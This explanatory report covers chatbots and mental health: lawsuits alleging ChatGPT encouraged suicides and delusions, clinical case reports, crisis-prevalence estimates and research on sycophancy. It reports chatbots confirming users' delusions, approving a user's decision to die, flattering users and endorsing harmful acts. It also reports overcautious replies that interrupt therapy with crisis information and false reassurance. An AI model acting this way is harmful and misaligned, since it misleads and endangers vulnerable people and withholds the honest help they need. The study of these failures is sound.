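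The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine, who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that ChatGPT became their son's "suicide coach" and systematically isolated him from the people who loved him. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argued in its answer to the court that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot of suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it.

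These two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a chatbot can recommend help a hundred times and still give dangerous replies in other messages. His earlier suicidal thoughts make it harder to prove that he would otherwise have lived, but they do not rule out that the chatbot helped cause his death, since a harmful reply may have more effect on someone already at risk.

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. According to Fortune (2025), the plaintiffs claim that OpenAI knowingly released GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, too early and despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. The table lists some of the main suits filed after Raine's.

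| Case | Person concerned | What the plaintiffs allege | Status on 1 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shamblin v. OpenAI* | Zane Shamblin, 23, who died by suicide | ChatGPT encouraged him to ignore his family and approved of his decision to die | Pending |
| *Lacey v. OpenAI* | Amaurie Lacey, 17, who died by suicide | ChatGPT caused addiction and depression, then helped him plan his death | Pending |
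| *Brooks*, *Irwin* and *Madden v. OpenAI* | Three living adults | ChatGPT caused a delusional disorder | Pending |
| *First County Bank v. OpenAI* | Suzanne Adams, whose son Stein-Erik Soelberg killed her and then himself | ChatGPT fed his delusions about her for months | Pending |
| *Habib v. OpenAI* | Mathias Habib, 15, of Lebanon, who died by suicide in April 2026 | ChatGPT adopted the role of a philosophy mentor and romanticised death | Pending; filed in October 2026 |

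Some of the alleged replies are very hard to defend. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) quotes from Shamblin's last exchange, at about four in the morning. When he indicated it was time to end his life, ChatGPT told him to "rest easy". If the log is accurate, the chatbot failed when any trained helper would have tried to keep him talking and bring in another person. He might have died that night anyway.

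The Soelberg case differs because the first victim was not the chatbot's user. The suit over Adams's death describes her as an innocent third party who never used ChatGPT, Collins, O'Brien and Ortutay (2025) report. Soelberg's estate brought a separate federal suit, and in April 2026 a judge refused to dismiss it, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. That ruling concerned whether the family could pursue two suits at once and did not address whether ChatGPT had harmed Soelberg.

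Many plaintiffs have a history of illness that could explain at least part of the harm. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder, which can cause delusions by itself. He alleges that ChatGPT worsened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

In February 2026 a California judge granted a petition to coordinate the suits and paused them until a trial judge took over. *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), from San Francisco Superior Court, contains both the order and the lawyers' petition. The petition covers Raine's case and the seven suits from November, and the lawyers emphasise that all eight concern GPT-4o and harm that arose in or after April 2025. One would expect such a cluster if a particular version was dangerous, but the same two organisations filed seven of the eight suits and may have chosen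 cases that fit together. The lawyers also assert that chatbots "can cause psychosis in unsuspecting users", which goes well beyond what psychiatrists have established.

By December 2026, Judge Ethan Schulman was handling 33 coordinated suits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. The maker of a defective product can be liable even if it was careful, but someone who sues over a service usually has to prove carelessness. Under either rule, the families must prove that ChatGPT contributed to the harm.

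State governments have a somewhat easier task, because they can generally win a case about misleading claims without proving why any particular person died. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on a single day in October 2026, following Florida's suit in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly accuse the company of promising safety that it did not deliver, and they cite suicides and delusions as examples. Even if the states win, the rulings might not settle whether the chatbots caused those harms.

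### Case reports of delusions and mania

Doctors have published case reports of patients whose delusions or mania developed alongside heavy chatbot use. A delusion is a false belief held firmly against clear evidence. Mania is a state of abnormally high energy, little sleep and often grandiose ideas, and it can include delusions. These reports are usually more reliable about diagnosis than lawsuits are, because a clinician examined the patient and is not seeking damages.

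Psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco described a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis who came to believe she could communicate with her dead brother through a chatbot. In her chat logs, the chatbot encouraged the belief and assured her that she was not crazy. She was also short of sleep and taking prescribed stimulants, both of which can contribute to psychosis.

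*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose behaviour had become increasingly disturbed over a week. In excerpts from his conversations, a chatbot appears to confirm his delusions and contradict medical advice. Shah and Morrin attribute the episode itself to a substance he had taken. Their report therefore supports the claim that a chatbot can reinforce a psychosis set off by something else and can interfere with treatment, which is narrower than the claim in the lawsuits.

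*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) also describes a patient whose psychosis seems to have begun before his heavy chatbot use. The 19-year-old man believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission, and doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis. After six weeks of medication, he had improved only a little. His parents noticed that he was becoming secretive, and he had begun to spend most evenings alone with an AI. The chatbot may have helped keep his illness going, but growing withdrawal is also a common symptom of psychosis.

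*Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) shows that one patient's symptoms can have many possible explanations. The parents of a 13-year-old girl found thousands of messages between her and a chatbot, the first sent three months before she reached hospital. When she asked about past lives and ancestral practices, its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. She later developed delusions of grandeur and heard the voices of ancestors, symptoms strikingly similar to the content of the conversations. But she also had a fever, cold symptoms, fluctuating confusion and a week of total insomnia. These can indicate a physical illness that affects the brain, and her doctors ordered extensive tests.

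Larger collections of cases leave the same ambiguity about whether the chatbots caused the harm. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* (Abesadze, Fernandes and Rubin, 2026) reviewed 35 reported instances in which psychotic symptoms began or worsened around the time of chatbot use. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) used 40 case reports to build simulated users for laboratory tests. Such collections probably overlap, and they include only cases that somebody found remarkable enough to report.

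Psychiatrists in Aarhus, Denmark, searched the electronic notes of nearly 54,000 patients for mentions of chatbots. They identified 38 patients whom chatbot use might have harmed, most often by worsening their delusions. Other patients had used chatbots constructively, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

Those 38 patients are about 0.07% of the total, which is a poor estimate of the real rate. Clinicians rarely asked about chatbots at the time, so the search probably missed many cases. The study also relied on clinicians' impressions of what the chatbot had done. Still, it shows that the problem occurs among patients in ordinary psychiatric services, not only among people who contact journalists or lawyers.

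### The dispute over "AI psychosis"

Journalists popularised the term "AI psychosis" in 2025, and some researchers have adopted it. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, use it for cases where intensive chatbot use is associated with delusional thinking. They tentatively propose that a user's vulnerabilities interact with software features such as sycophancy. *Characterizing the spiral* uses the more cautious term "AI-associated delusions" and acknowledges that little is known about the exact mechanisms.

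One objection to calling these cases psychosis is that most of the reports centre on delusions, whereas psychosis can also involve hallucinations and disorganised speech. Some of the patients were manic, some had taken drugs and others were already ill before they used a chatbot. Using a single name for all these cases suggests that the patients share a new disease, which neither of the main diagnostic manuals recognises.

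The name also suggests that chatbots cause the illness. Psychiatrists have long known that patients build delusions out of the technology around them, and earlier patients believed that radios or televisions were sending them personal messages. A delusion about ChatGPT might be only the current version of this, in which case the same person would have become ill anyway, with a different delusion. Doctors who accept the label too quickly might also overlook another cause, such as a drug, an infection or bipolar disorder.

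Unlike a radio or television, which cannot reply to a person who thinks it is addressing them, a chatbot can agree with a delusion, add details and continue all night. This makes it plausible that chatbots worsen delusions in a way older technology did not. "AI-associated" seems the better term for now, because it prompts clinicians to ask about chatbot use without assuming that the chatbot was the cause, which the case reports leave open.

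### How many users show signs of a crisis

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The numbers in the last column are based on the figure of about 800 million weekly users that OpenAI reported that month.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Number among 800 million |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
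| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

OpenAI made these estimates by working with clinicians to define warning signs in each category and using automated tools to search conversations for them. The company cautioned that conversations with these signs are so rare that small changes in method can greatly alter the result.

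This is a serious limitation. If an automated tool wrongly flagged only one user in a thousand, perhaps for writing a novel or worrying about a friend, those errors alone would come to 0.10% of users, more than the estimate for psychosis and mania. The tool could also miss people who hide their distress. Outside researchers cannot easily check for either kind of error because OpenAI holds the conversations.

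Even accurate figures would not show that ChatGPT causes these conditions. About one person in 300 worldwide has schizophrenia. If they used ChatGPT at the same rate as everyone else, they would make up about 2.7 million of its 800 million users. In the United States, about one adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide each year. Many ChatGPT users would therefore be in crisis even if it had no effect on their mental health.

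OpenAI's estimates are better evidence of exposure to risk than of harm. If 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning and ChatGPT answers badly in 1% of those cases, 12,000 people a week get a bad answer at a dangerous moment. That is a strong reason to test how the model responds, though the estimates cannot show how many people it has harmed.

### How many deaths to expect if chatbots had no effect

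A similar calculation puts the deaths in the lawsuits into perspective. The plaintiffs' petition cites over 700 million weekly ChatGPT users in August 2025, and use has grown since, so one billion is a convenient round number for today. The World Health Organization's estimates imply a global suicide rate of about 9 deaths per 100,000 people a year. If ChatGPT had no effect on suicide and its users faced the average risk, the expected number of deaths among them would be

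1,000,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 90,000 a year,

or around 1,700 a week. Most of these people would have used ChatGPT within days of their death, simply because weekly users are by definition recent users.

The true number could be quite different, though no plausible adjustment would make it small. Suicide rates vary greatly between countries, and ChatGPT has few users among young children, who almost never die by suicide. People who turn to a chatbot in distress may also face a higher risk than the average user.

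If one in twenty of those 90,000 people had told ChatGPT about their suicidal thoughts, relatives could find such a conversation on a phone or laptop after 4,500 deaths a year. Thirty-three coordinated suits, some brought by living people, are few by comparison, so we cannot conclude from the number of known deaths that ChatGPT increases the suicide rate.

It also cannot show that ChatGPT is harmless. If ChatGPT increased suicides among its users by 1%, another 900 people would die every year, about 27 times the number of coordinated suits, and a 1% reduction would save 900 people a year. Either effect would be hard to see in national statistics, because suicide rates often change by more than 1% from year to year for other reasons.

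The calculation also can't settle individual cases. Among a billion users, it is unsurprising if some suicides follow chatbot use by coincidence, but the base rate does not account for a reply that encouraged someone to die. A court has to judge that reply and its effect on one person, while a regulator also needs to know how chatbots affect users as a whole.

### Heavy use, loneliness and dependence

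Loneliness and dependence are common enough to study in experiments, which avoids many of the problems of counting deaths. In the largest early experiment, researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to different kinds of conversation, some personal and some not.

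Participants who used ChatGPT most were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable with other people. The experiment could not show that heavy use makes people lonely, although many news stories presented this result as evidence that it does. The researchers randomly assigned the type of voice and conversation, but participants chose how far to exceed the five-minute minimum, so lonely people may simply have talked to ChatGPT more. The experiment also had no group without a chatbot, so it could not measure the effect of using one.

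The results from random assignment are more mixed. Personal conversations led to slightly more loneliness but less emotional dependence than open-ended ones. Voice appeared better than text at low levels of use, but this advantage faded among heavy users. None of these effects fits the simple explanation that intimate conversations with a machine make people dependent.

Other experiments have found short-term relief. A team led by a researcher at Harvard Business School found that a brief conversation with a companion chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as a conversation with another person, and more than watching videos did. In the team's week-long study, participants felt less lonely after their daily conversations.

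People could feel better after a conversation with a chatbot and still become lonelier over a year. Someone who feels better may have less reason to phone a friend that evening, and the resulting loneliness might appear only after months. A four-week study is too short to test this, and researchers cannot easily ask people to stay away from chatbots for a year. For now, there is fairly good evidence that heavy use goes together with loneliness, but only weak evidence that it causes loneliness.

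### People who say a chatbot kept them alive

Some users believe that a chatbot saved their life. The best-known evidence comes from Stanford researchers, who surveyed 1,006 student users of the companion chatbot Replika. Thirty of them, or 3%, reported that it had stopped them from attempting suicide.

Such testimony deserves to be taken seriously because a survivor can describe what they were about to do and what changed their mind, while a court has to infer the state of mind of someone who has died. A patient reply from a chatbot at three in the morning also plausibly helps some people through the worst hours, especially if they did not want to wake anyone.

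But the survey has the same weakness as the lawsuits, since nobody knows what those 30 students would have done without Replika. Suicidal crises often pass within hours, and people who survive one may credit whatever they were doing at the time. The survey also sampled only Replika users and could not include any who had died. More than a million people a week show signs of suicidal planning to ChatGPT, so many would survive and be grateful to it even if its replies made no difference. The survey justifies studying possible benefits, but it is too weak to support a comparison of lives saved with lives lost.

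### Why case reports cannot settle the question

A case report lacks a comparison. Doctors who suspect that a drug is causing a symptom often stop the drug to see whether the symptom fades, and occasionally restart it to see whether the symptom returns. This test rarely works with chatbots, because a patient who enters hospital may lose access to the chatbot, start medication and begin to sleep again in the same few days. If the patient recovers, any of those changes could be responsible.

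Chat logs can help establish the order of events. If a user's first delusional message came before any encouragement from the chatbot, the chatbot probably did not originate the belief, though it may have strengthened it. If the chatbot introduced the idea and the user adopted it over the following weeks, a causal role is more likely. Even then, an illness that had already begun may have influenced the conversation, since early mania can make people sleep less, write more and ask stranger questions.

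Researchers could run a case-crossover study, comparing each patient's chatbot use in the days before a crisis with the same patient's use in ordinary weeks. Because each patient serves as their own comparison, this removes the influence of anything that stays the same, such as family history. It would not rule out that early symptoms drove up use, but it would be much better evidence than a collection of striking stories.

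An ordinary randomised trial would be more convincing but is impractical for suicide. At a rate of 9 suicides per 100,000 people a year, a year-long trial would need roughly 260,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting even a doubling of the rate, and about 18 million in each group to detect a 10% increase. An ethics committee would also refuse to let researchers assign suicidal people to a chatbot they suspected of being dangerous.

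Companies with hundreds of millions of users could get around both obstacles when they update their models. A developer that expects a new version to handle delusions more safely could give it to a randomly chosen half of its users at once and to the other half three months later. Everyone would get the new version, and the three-month gap would amount to a randomised trial.

The developer would then need to know what happened to users outside the chat. Users could agree to let independent researchers link their accounts to hospital and death records, which would be easiest in countries with national health registers, such as Denmark. Few countries have such registers and many users would refuse, so the study would probably have to measure emergency admissions for psychosis or self-harm, which are much more common than suicides. Because it would compare two versions of a chatbot, the study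 could not show what would happen if people had no chatbot, but it could establish whether the way a chatbot responds changes how many of its users end up in hospital.

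## Why do chatbots agree with delusions and despair?

Chatbots agree too readily largely because developers train them on people's ratings of replies, and people often like to hear that they are right. This preference is usually small, but training can turn it into a strong tendency to agree. By mid-2026 the best models in one careful test rarely confirmed a simulated user's delusion, while three freely downloadable models did so in more than half of their replies.

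### Agreeing with the feeling and agreeing with the belief

Agreement can be appropriate. Someone who says that losing their job has hurt them is right, and a chatbot that disputed it would be useless and unkind. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts only inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment when the situation calls for correction or doubt.

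Therapists have to make the same distinction. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) reviewed ten guidelines and manuals that American and British health bodies publish or recommend. Most stress empathy and a good relationship with the client. They also warn therapists not to collude with delusions or enable suicidal thinking, and tell them to challenge the client's thinking where appropriate. Therapists can do all of this by validating the feeling without confirming the belief, which Aquilina and colleagues call "non-collusive empathy".

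Suppose a woman writes that her neighbours have hidden microphones in her smoke alarms, and that she has slept in her car for three nights. A sycophantic chatbot might answer, "That sounds terrifying. You were right to trust your instincts and get out. Don't let them know you've found the microphones." A therapist might say, "Feeling watched in your own home and sleeping in your car for three nights sounds frightening and exhausting. I'm not convinced there are microphones, but I'd like to hear what these nights have been like. Is there someone you trust who could stay with you?"

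Both replies begin with sympathy, so someone who rated them for kindness might score them equally. But the chatbot treats the microphones as real and gives advice that makes sense only if they exist. The therapist expresses doubt only once, because blunt contradiction can make a deluded person defensive and end the conversation. The therapist then moves on to sleep, safety and company, which the woman may be willing to discuss.

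The distinction applies to despair too. A man who writes that his family would be better off without him is in real pain, and he is very probably wrong about his family.

### How ratings become a habit of agreeing

Developers adjust a chatbot to score well with a reward model, which has learned to predict people's ratings. This can produce sycophancy.

A user writes, "My sister forgot my birthday. She obviously hates me." Reply A agrees that the sister doesn't care. Reply B says that it hurts to be forgotten and asks whether anything else could explain it. Of 100 raters, 55 prefer A and 45 prefer B. In the usual formula, the gap between the two scores is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer A:

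score of A − score of B = ln(55 ÷ 45) ≈ 0.20

Suppose the chatbot initially writes each kind of reply half the time. The standard method of training multiplies the odds of reply A by e^(k × 0.20), where *k* is how strongly the developer favours high scores over keeping the chatbot close to its earlier behaviour. If *k* is 10, the odds become about 7.4 to 1, and the chatbot agrees 88% of the time.

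| Strength of training (*k*) | Share of agreeing replies if 55% of raters prefer agreement | Share if 45% prefer it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 73% | 27% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% |
| 20 | 98% | 2% |

Training on ratings from people who were almost evenly divided produced a chatbot that nearly always agrees. The last column shows that the same procedure nearly eliminates agreement if raters lean slightly the other way. This kind of training exaggerates whatever preference the ratings contain and is not itself biased towards flattery.

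The reward model also scores replies to messages that no rater saw. If it has learned from thousands of harmless conversations that raters tend to prefer agreement, it may give a high score to the reply that agrees about the microphones.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) first systematically demonstrated sycophancy in commercial assistants, testing five from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants were more positive about a poem or an argument when the user claimed to like it, and they often accepted a user's mistake about who wrote a famous poem. When the user challenged a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

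To find the cause, the researchers analysed 15,000 comparisons made by human raters for Anthropic. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which reply the raters preferred, but they also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. The reward model used to train Claude 2 also rewarded both agreement and truthfulness. When a user stated a misconception, it scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply scored higher in 45% of cases.

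The evidence that optimisation amplifies sycophancy is mixed. Two kinds of sycophancy, biased feedback and repeating users' mistakes, increased during Claude 2's training. But when Sharma and colleagues used the same reward model only to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies repeated fewer mistakes and agreed with fewer wrong answers, perhaps because the reward for truthfulness sometimes outweighs the reward for agreement. The model was also sycophantic before this optimisation began, so it had probably picked up some of the habit from imitating human text and sample dialogues.

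Later research suggests that human raters are less to blame. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, examined three large collections in which people compared two replies. The two replies were most often equally agreeable. When they differed, raters in two of the collections tended to choose the more agreeable one, by margins of 9 and 11 percentage points of all comparisons. In the third collection, Community Alignment, the margin was only 1.5 points. The preference was often strongest when the user was right and agreement was warranted.

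The results for personal and moral questions are less reassuring. When users made invalid claims about such matters, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing models, favoured the more agreeable reply by 23 points. The Community Alignment annotators, whom researchers recruited in five countries, favoured the less agreeable reply by 2 points, and by 8 points when users made unsupported claims about themselves. Whether training on ratings makes a model sycophantic therefore depends a good deal on whom the developer asks and how.

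Developers now also use language models to grade replies against written criteria, which can introduce the same problem without human raters. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write criteria for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy in their instructions. The supportiveness criteria penalised replies that "challenge the user's position", and the social harmony criteria rewarded avoiding contentious corrections "even when the user is factually wrong".

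The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 20 such sets of criteria. Every copy agreed inappropriately more often than a copy trained to value the opposite. On average, the first group did so 39.9% of the time and the second 36.9%. The gap grew from 0.3 points after ten training steps to 1.7 after 500, and it was still growing when training stopped at 1,000. But the researchers had picked values that were likely to cause trouble, and 20 randomly chosen values had no consistent effect. The experiment shows that a well-meaning developer could ask for a supportive chatbot and get a more sycophantic one, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

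### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had this problem with GPT-4o, a model that hundreds of millions of people used. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) reports that an update the company finished releasing on 25 April 2025 made the model flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger, urge impulsive actions and reinforce negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day, which took about 24 hours.

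The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. This was like adding more raters who preferred reply A in the earlier example. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

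The company's tests also failed to catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released it because of the positive results from users. Its release process had no test for sycophancy at the time. Because OpenAI relied on users' approval both to train the model and to check it, the check was likely to miss the fault that the training had introduced. A therapist who judged treatment only by patients' satisfaction at the end of each session would be likely to miss the same kind of fault.

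OpenAI withdrew the worst version of GPT-4o within days, so it cannot by itself explain conversations that went on for months, including some in the lawsuits. The company restored an earlier version with what it called more balanced responses, but researchers' experiments on versions of GPT-4o suggest that the restored model was still quite sycophantic.

### What training for warmth does to accuracy

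Many companies want their chatbots to sound friendly, and makers of companion and therapy products have more reason than most. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a friendlier tone changes what a model tells people. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one more warmly, with instructions to keep the meaning and the facts the same. They then trained five models, ranging from the small Llama-8b to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies.

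On questions about medicine, trivia, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than that of the original models. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to about 12 points when the user expressed sadness. A therapy chatbot would often talk to users who are sad or hold false beliefs.

Training on any new set of replies can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. These models stayed about as accurate as the originals, and one improved. The warm models, except the smallest, did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, and they refused harmful requests just as often. A company that relied on such tests would probably not notice the problem.

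The likely explanation is that warmth and agreement go together in human writing. People soften hard truths for a friend who is upset, so a model that imitates the friend's tone may also imitate the softening. This isn't inevitable, since good therapists are warm and still disagree. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on that kind of honest disagreement, but their main tests used questions with clear right answers, which conversations about someone's marriage rarely have.

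### How often models take the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots' judgments with people's on questions without a clear answer. The 11 models they tested, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini and Llama, affirmed what users had done or planned to do 49% more often than people did.

Cheng and colleagues drew some of their cases from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose 2,000 posts in which the community had judged the writer at fault. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of these cases. Strangers on Reddit are probably harsher than a friend would be, but the researchers got similar results when they used other people's judgments as the baseline.

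They also gave the models 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and report a 47% endorsement rate. That rate excludes replies that took no clear position. For a typical model, it covers only about 1,400 of the statements, so outright endorsements made up roughly a tenth of all replies, which is still too many.

The researchers then measured how sycophancy affects people. In the most realistic of their three experiments, 800 Americans discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight turns. Half talked to a version that took their side, and half to a version that did not. Afterwards, those who had used the sycophantic version rated themselves as more in the right than the other half did, by about one point on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.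 The effects were larger in the other two experiments, in which people read a single reply to an imagined conflict.

The participants nevertheless rated the sycophantic chatbot's replies as better, trusted it more and were 13% more willing to return to it. Many described it as "objective" or "fair". People who feel this way will press the thumbs-up button, which is the first step in the argument about training.

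These experiments compared a chatbot that agreed with one that disapproved, but did not include a neutral one. We therefore cannot tell how much of the difference came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more contrite. The experiments also measured only people's intentions immediately after the exchange, not whether anyone later apologised.

Cheng and colleagues found that making a reply sound friendly rather than machine-like had no effect on whether readers felt in the right or wanted to make amends. This appears to conflict with the research on warmth, but the study kept the advice the same and changed only the wording. Ibrahim and colleagues found that training a model to sound warm also changes its answers. A warm tone by itself may therefore do users little harm, but a developer who trains for it risks making the model agree with users more.

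### Tests with deluded and suicidal users

The tests described so far involved ordinary users, but a therapy chatbot would also be used by people with severe illness. Moore and colleagues gave models, including GPT-4o, messages from imagined clients with delusions, suicidal thoughts, hallucinations or mania. To give the models the best possible chance, they supplied a summary of good therapeutic practice as instructions. The models, including larger and newer ones, still responded inappropriately to some of these conditions and encouraged some clients' delusions, which Moore and colleagues think was probably due to sycophancy.

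The models also expressed stigma towards people with mental health conditions, which is almost the opposite of flattery, so making a chatbot less sycophantic would not automatically make it a good therapist. Making it more cautious would not be enough either, since Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*, found models interrupting therapy exercises with crisis information and false reassurance.

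Moore and colleagues studied models available in April 2025. *Lost in Delusion*, published by Aquilina and colleagues in June 2026, tests newer models and better isolates the effect of a delusion. The researchers built 30 simulated users from features of 40 reported cases and had a language model write the users' messages. Each 16-turn conversation began casually, became steadily more distressed, and ended with four turns in which the user mentioned self-harm, suicide or harming someone else.

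Each simulated user went through the conversation in two versions, once only distressed and once also holding a delusion, such as that the AI was conscious or that they had a divine mission. Differences between the two versions therefore probably come from the delusion.

| Model | Share of replies that confirmed the delusion at least partly | How often the model directed the user to help in the last four turns |
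|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Under 5% | More often with a delusion |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Under 5% | More often with a delusion |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41% | More often with a delusion |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53–61% | Less often with a delusion |
| OLMo 3 7B | 53–61% | In 66% of conversations without a delusion, 22% with one |
| Qwen3 30B | 53–61% | In 37% of conversations without a delusion, 11% with one |

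(The researchers give a single range for the last three models.)

When the researchers had each of the weaker models assess the user before replying, it detected at least moderate distress in 88% to 99% of the final turns with a delusion, almost as often as in those without one. But the assessment didn't reduce the models' confirmation of delusions. If the user presented self-harm as part of a spiritual purpose, for example, a model could detect the distress and then answer as though the purpose were real.

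Qwen3 performed badly even when users were distressed but not delusional. In 63% of these conversations, it never directed the user to professional or personal help during the final turns, although the user was talking about suicide or violence. A chatbot can therefore fail a despairing user by offering only sympathy.

The results for GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 are good news because they show that a language model can avoid confirming delusions under this kind of pressure. However, Claude Haiku 4.5 dismissed the user's emotions more than GPT-5.5 did (0.71 versus 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 2), and GPT-5.5 came closer to what a therapist would do. Companies replace their models several times a year, so these figures describe the systems of spring 2026. The weaker models still matter because anyone can download them and use them to build a companion or therapy app.

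Size doesn't fully explain the gap. Llama 3.3 70B is much larger than the three weakest models but still confirmed delusions in 41% of its replies. Aquilina and colleagues suspect that the companies behind the two best models trained them on examples that reward comforting a person without endorsing the delusion. Those companies do not publish their training data, so this remains a guess.

The tests also have limits. An AI model graded the replies, although it agreed fairly well with human graders on safety. The simulated users held only three kinds of delusion, which did not include the fear of persecution in the microphone example. Sixteen turns is very short compared with the thousands of messages in some reported cases.

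Suhas and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which 34.4% of conversations with popular character chatbots left the simulated user worse off on psychiatric questionnaires. This figure needs more caution than the others because a language model played the patient and filled in the questionnaires after talking to another model. Readers can judge from the text whether a reply confirms a delusion, but not whether a real person would have deteriorated.

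### How agreement builds up in a long conversation

Even a low failure rate adds up over many messages. If a chatbot confirmed a delusion in 2% of its replies, at random, a conversation with 16 replies would have a 28% chance of containing at least one such failure, and a conversation with 200 replies would have a 98% chance. In practice failures probably cluster, so fewer users see one, but those who do see many.

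They are likely to cluster because a language model writes each reply as a continuation of the whole conversation so far, including its own earlier messages. If the chatbot has discussed the microphones as real ten times, the most natural continuation is an eleventh reply that does the same, because a sudden reversal would look out of place in the text.

Aquilina and colleagues call this accumulation "narrative debt" and offer it as a hypothesis. In the conversations with delusions, a model that had accepted the user's premises for several turns in a row was less likely to direct the user to help (a correlation of −0.44). In the conversations about distress alone, the correlation was weakly positive (0.26), which suggests that accepting premises does more harm when they are false. But weaker models may be worse at both questioning premises and directing users to help, so the early agreement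 may not have caused the later failure.

A long conversation does not seem to be enough on its own to make chatbots agree more. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a conversation of 32,000 tokens, or roughly 24,000 words, before a test message. After questions about mathematics, science and programming, 14 models gave inappropriate agreement slightly less often than with no prior conversation. After a personal conversation, they did so about two percentage points more often, even if it came from a different user. Other evidence points to models becoming less safe over several turns. Suhas and colleagues cite a test of 27 models on medical ethics in which the median safety score fell from 9.5 to 5.0, but the simulated users were trying to make the models break their rules.

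Many assistants also have a memory, which stores facts about the user and adds them to later conversations. Bhattacharjee and colleagues imitated this by placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message. Inappropriate agreement rose in all 14 models, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else had little effect, so the models were apparently adapting to the individual user.

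These tests used an invented profile that was always relevant, whereas real memories often are not. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a general effect. Even so, memory could weaken a natural safeguard. Without memory, a new chat starts with no record of the microphones, but a model with memory may continue from where the old conversation ended.

The user also changes during the conversation. Suppose the woman at first thinks there is a 10% chance that her neighbours are listening, or odds of 1 to 9. She regards the chatbot as a fair judge that is twice as likely to agree with her if she is right as if she is wrong, so each time it agrees, she should double the odds. After five agreeing replies the odds are 32 to 9, or 78%, and after ten they are 1,024 to 9, or more than 99%.

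Her reasoning is sound only if the chatbot judges fairly and makes a fresh judgment in each reply. A chatbot that would have agreed either way has given her no evidence, so her estimate should still be 10%. The participants who called a sycophantic chatbot "objective" made the same mistake about their quarrels. The calculation applies better to someone who is still wondering than to someone with an established delusion, which by definition doesn't respond to evidence.

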